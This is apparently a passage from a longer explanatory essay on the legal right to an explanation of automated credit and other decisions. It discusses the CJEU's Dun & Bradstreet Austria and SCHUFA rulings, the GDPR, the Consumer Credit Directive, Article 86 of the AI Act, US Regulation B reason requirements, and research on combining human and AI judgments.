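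An AI's overall accuracy may not be enough reason to let it decide alone. Doing so would have improved the used-car decisions, but in radiology the AI alone detected only 71.4% of the X-rays with lesions, while the radiologists who worked with it detected 90.4%. The AI's overall accuracy looked respectable because it rarely raised false alarms. Accuracy tests also cover only cases like those tested, so a model that is right for the wrong reason can pass them.

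However, the reply does not show that explanations are the best way to combine people with AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied an alternative in which people never see the AI's advice. One person and the AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without knowing the AI's answer.

Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 human decisions from 10 datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. It was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all 10 datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. Compared with 16 conditions in which people had seen explanations, it was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. The three in which it was worse all came from a task on fake hotel reviews, where people alone did hardly better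 than chance.

The procedure works because people tend to keep their first answer. When correct AI advice contradicted them, they adopted it only 34% of the time. A second person who had not seen the advice agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who saw the advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If the AI were biased or less accurate, the procedure could do worse than ordinary advice.

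It also requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, which a bank might consider too expensive for small loans. It may reduce wrong refusals, but an applicant still does not learn from it why she was refused or which record to correct.

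## Legal duties to explain and what happens in practice

A bank can improve its decisions without telling applicants anything about them. Whether the law requires it to give them a reason depends on where they live, what they applied for and how much the software contributed to the decision.

### A refused phone contract

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The dispute began when a mobile operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend a phone contract with a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, because an automated credit assessment had found that CK could not afford it. The contract cost €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had made the assessment.

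CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. The agency had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but this did not let her understand where the score came from. The ruling became final, yet the agency sent her nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

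CK sued again. The Administrative Court in Vienna now had to work out exactly what the agency must disclose, so it appointed an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the formula assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when a formula treats everyone in their thirties alike

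The expert said the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received showed that her credit standing was very good, while she had actually been assessed as unable to pay €10 a month.

In February 2022 the Vienna court referred six questions to the CJEU. It asked how detailed the information must be, whether it must enable the person to contest the decision effectively, and whether the person must be able to verify its accuracy. It also asked what should happen when the information includes trade secrets or other people's data. Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the court asked whether EU law allowed this.

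### What the court said a company must explain

CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's introductory recitals, and Górski reports that scholars disagreed about whether people had a right to an explanation or merely a right to be informed. The CJEU settled this on 27 February 2025, holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The court reasoned mainly that people cannot properly use their GDPR right to contest an automated decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

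The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how they led to the result. The description must be concise and in plain language, and the company is not excused because its calculations are complex. The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement, which a plausible account written afterwards without regard to what the software had done would not meet.

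Sending CK the algorithm would not be enough either, because the court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The court also cited EU guidelines under which a company does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm, so CK can't rely on this right to insist that the agency show her all of it.

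The court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, like the required income of 65,000 in the loan example. But the judgment does not specify which changes a company must describe, or how many, so a company could still choose the ones that suit it.

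The court gave CK less ability to verify the explanation than the expert had recommended. It pointed out that another part of Article 15 already entitles her to see the data about her and check that they are correct. It added that if the real assessment differed from the one the agency had told her about, she could demand the real one and an explanation of the difference. But it did not require the agency to give her the means of checking that the explanation matched the calculation, although the Vienna court had warned that without such a check, any company could provide false information and the right would be useless. In practice, CK needs an authority or a judge to check this for her.

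Under the ruling on trade secrets, a company that considers information secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Because this weighing must happen case by case, EU law does not allow Austria's general exclusion for trade secrets. An independent body can therefore examine the formula, but only once there is a dispute.

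### When a score counts as a decision

Article 15(1)(h) applies at least to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency, the CJEU rejected the argument that credit agencies make no decisions and only supply a number to the lender. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the court's first opportunity to interpret the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

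A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method in general terms, but would not disclose what information it had used or how it had weighted it. It said that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court relied on the finding that a low score leads to a refusal in almost all cases, as Noguera's *Introductory Note* to the case explains.

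The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask only the lender for an explanation, and the lender generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. The agency would know, but would have no duty to explain it. Treating the score as a decision places that duty on the agency.

Under the ruling, a lender may not be drawing strongly on a score if the loan officer actually weighs other evidence and often departs from the score. In that case, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). Yet experiments on overreliance show that a score can mislead people even when they are free to reject it.

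### Three European rights

Two newer EU laws cover some cases that the GDPR does not. They are the Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | An assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
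| Content | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and likely consequences of the processing | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | Clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the processing, which can be a credit agency | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |

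The right to an explanation is much easier to trigger under the directive than under the GDPR. Automated processing only has to be "involved", so a borrower can ask for an explanation even if a loan officer made the final decision. The borrower can also express a view and request a review. Górski considers this an improvement on the GDPR but finds the content of the right just as vague, since the directive does not define "logic", "significance" or "effects". He expects courts to look to the GDPR's similar wording for guidance, in which case the Dun & Bradstreet judgment would influence what lenders have to write.

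The directive also restricts lenders to basing the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. Applicants can check an explanation against this rule. If a lender's letter reveals that an applicant's social contacts lowered her score, she has a legal objection whether or not the contacts predict repayment. But a directive takes effect through national laws, so her position also depends on how her country has written and enforced the rules. CK's phone contract was probably not consumer credit, so someone in CK's position would still have to rely on the GDPR.

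Article 86 could matter most outside lending. When a manager rejects a job applicant partly because of a ranking by software, the decision is not solely automated, so the GDPR right may not apply. Article 86 requires only that the manager decided "on the basis of" the output. But it applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the right, so Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring. This seems right for ordinary consumer loans, but a self-employed person who borrows for her business is not a consumer and might still need Article 86 if a loan officer took part in the decision.

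### When Article 86 takes effect

The start date of Article 86 is hard to determine. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026 (Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* has the amended text). Shortly before that, the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. For systems used in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the full schedule).

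The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amending regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not postpone it. Read alone, the article has therefore applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

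For high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, a transitional rule applies the AI Act to the organisations using them only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Taken literally, this excludes every such system in use today, so a rejected job applicant probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027. After that date, a company that keeps its old software unchanged could remain exempt indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

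Enforcement is also weaker than for other duties in the AI Act. The act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching certain listed provisions, but Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* shows that Article 86 is not one of them. People can complain to a supervisory authority, and member states may set their own penalties. The amending regulation lets the EU's AI Office fine companies for breaching any provision, but only for systems it supervises directly, such as those built into very large online platforms.

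### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision, so applicants don't have to prove how much of it was automated.

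Under the official interpretations of Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system must name factors that the system actually scored, and may not leave out a principal reason. It must give the actual reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she would not see what that has to do with creditworthiness. Like the CJEU's phrase "actually applied", this requirement puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, and the interpretations advise that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

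Lenders also have a choice of baseline. The interpretations accept a comparison between the applicant's points on each factor and the average for people who only just passed, and they equally accept a comparison with the average for all applicants. In the loan model, the refused applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 30, in thousands. Suppose people who just pass have an average income of 40 and an average debt of 20, while the averages for all applicants are 35 and 10. Leaving the missed payment aside, she falls short as follows:

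| Comparison group | Points lost on income | Points lost on debt | Top reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who just passed | 10 | 5 | Income |
| All applicants | 5 | 10 | Debt |

If the bank stated only the larger of the two, it could lawfully give either reason for the same refusal. Neither reason would tell her how much more she would need to earn or how much debt she would need to repay.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated in a 2022 circular that lenders using complex models must still give specific and accurate reasons, and that they cannot be excused because a model is too opaque to understand. A circular only interprets the law, so an agency can withdraw it without changing the duty in the statute. According to *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026), more recent federal guidance has stopped short of setting rules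 for banks' use of AI. Harker thinks bank examiners already have some suitable tools.

### The dispute over the OCC's framework

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), guidance for its examiners. The title is the term that the US government now uses for all AI. The guidance covers credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC used AI to help prepare the guidance.

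Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the OCC's framework ignores the risk of unfair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The OCC describes the framework as a resource for examiners that creates no enforceable standards and sets no new expectations for banks (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). Examiners are to use it to supplement existing practices, including those for compliance, and are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

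On this account, applicants lose nothing under the framework, because the duty to state specific reasons remains in force. Better Markets' concern is still reasonable, since guidance influences what examiners look for. An examiner who checks only that a refusal notice lists reasons, without comparing them with what the model did, would miss a false one. The framework does let banks classify their uses of AI by potential consequences and human oversight instead of technical sophistication. Depending on the examiners, a simple scoring formula that refuses thousands of people could then receive close attention.

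### What courts and authorities have done

*The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (2024), by Ljubiša Metikoš and Jef Ausloos, collects decisions on these rights by European courts and data protection authorities. Górski relies heavily on its findings. People had asked companies for source code, algorithms and the exact formulas behind their credit scores. The courts accepted that companies have interests to protect, and mostly concluded that they need not disclose enough for people to recalculate their scores. A company could usually satisfy the courts by disclosing the categories of data, the main factors, the purpose of the model and the role of automation.

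Before the CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet judgment, some courts required only global explanations. An appeal court in Amsterdam held that a company had to disclose the weights its system used across all cases, but not how those weights affected the individual's result. Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Both rulings are hard to reconcile with Dun & Bradstreet, which requires an explanation of the result the person received.

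Authorities have sometimes gone further than these courts. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its algorithm refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit score and a high regular income. When the customer asked why, the bank gave only general information about its scoring procedure and would not say what had counted against him. According to Górski, this authority was the first to require a justification when a decision involves automated processing. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated refusals adequately. In the United States, the settlement with the student lender Earnest included an allegation that it had sent inaccurate refusal notices.

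Organisations may also have a duty to give an explanation that they cannot produce. The SCHUFA judgment identified one cause, where the lender has the duty to explain but another company holds the details of the calculation. Another cause is the passage of time. To comply with the CJEU's ruling, Dun & Bradstreet has to describe an assessment it made before October 2019, under its former name, Bisnode. It can do this reliably only if it kept CK's data and the version of the formula it used at the time. Keeping such records is feasible for a large lender, as Goldman Sachs showed in the Apple Card investigation.

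### What disputes leave out

These cases show which explanations judges and officials consider sufficient, and a few show serious failures. They cannot show how often lenders give bad explanations, because most people who receive one never go to court. CK spent more than five years before an authority and several courts over a contract worth €120 a year. Few people would do the same, and those who do probably differ from other refused applicants in how much time, money and confidence they have.

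Counting complaints can even make the worse lender look better. Two lenders might each refuse 10,000 people. The first names a disputed record in each letter, and 200 people complain. The second blames every refusal on low income, although its model's decisions often depended on something else, and 20 people complain. The second lender gets fewer complaints because its false explanations leave applicants unaware that they have anything to dispute.

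A rise in fines is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean that explanations have become worse, that authorities have hired more staff, or that people have learned about their rights. Cases may also settle before anyone has established the facts. To measure how well lenders comply, an authority would have to draw a random sample of refusals, including those nobody disputed, and rerun the models to check whether the stated reasons were true.

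### Explanation or justification

Górski doubts that better technical explanations would solve the problem. He calls them a "regulatory fiction" when they satisfy the law on paper but leave consumers unable to act. In earlier experiments he cites, legal professionals saw passages in which a method such as LIME had marked the words that most influenced a classifier's output. They were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and did not know how to interpret the markings. Most borrowers would probably struggle with such explanations too.

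Górski's alternative draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it to others. Technical methods describe the discovery, while the reasoned argument he wants from banks is a justification. He compares a bank that buys a credit score to a judge who consults an expert witness. The judge may nearly always follow the expert, but must still give reasons and cannot simply write that an expert has decided the case. EU guidelines partly support him, because under them companies should explain why they consider certain data and a given profile relevant, as well as which data they used.

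The Dun & Bradstreet judgment supports half of this argument. The CJEU agreed that formulas and lists of steps do not help people, and that an explanation should enable them to contest the decision. But it required companies to describe what they did, which belongs to the context of discovery. If CK's address had determined her score, a persuasive argument for refusing her would not comply. The judgment also does not require the agency to show that using her address was reasonable. She would have to raise that herself when contesting the decision, using the explanation as evidence.

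Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case file and the output of technical methods, with a layer of logical rules to keep the justifications accurate. That would lower the cost, but someone would still have to check that each justification matched the real cause of the refusal.

The case for the existing rights is stronger than the criticism suggests. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), published by Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), points out that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. Even a crude explanation can be enough. An applicant who learns only that a missed payment counted against her can dispute the record if it is wrong. Legal duties also affect companies that nobody sues. Górski reports that the law is one of the main reasons financial institutions adopt internal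 rules on explanation, and that they have much less motivation without it.

BEUC, the European umbrella group for consumer organisations, wants to strengthen these rights. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that the GDPR's definition of the right also applies to the AI Act. If so, the standard from CK's case would cover explanations under Article 86. BEUC also asks the EU for clear guidelines to ensure that explanations are meaningful, actionable, and linked to enforcement and redress. The link to enforcement might have helped CK most, since the agency told her nothing more even after a final ruling in her favour in 2019.
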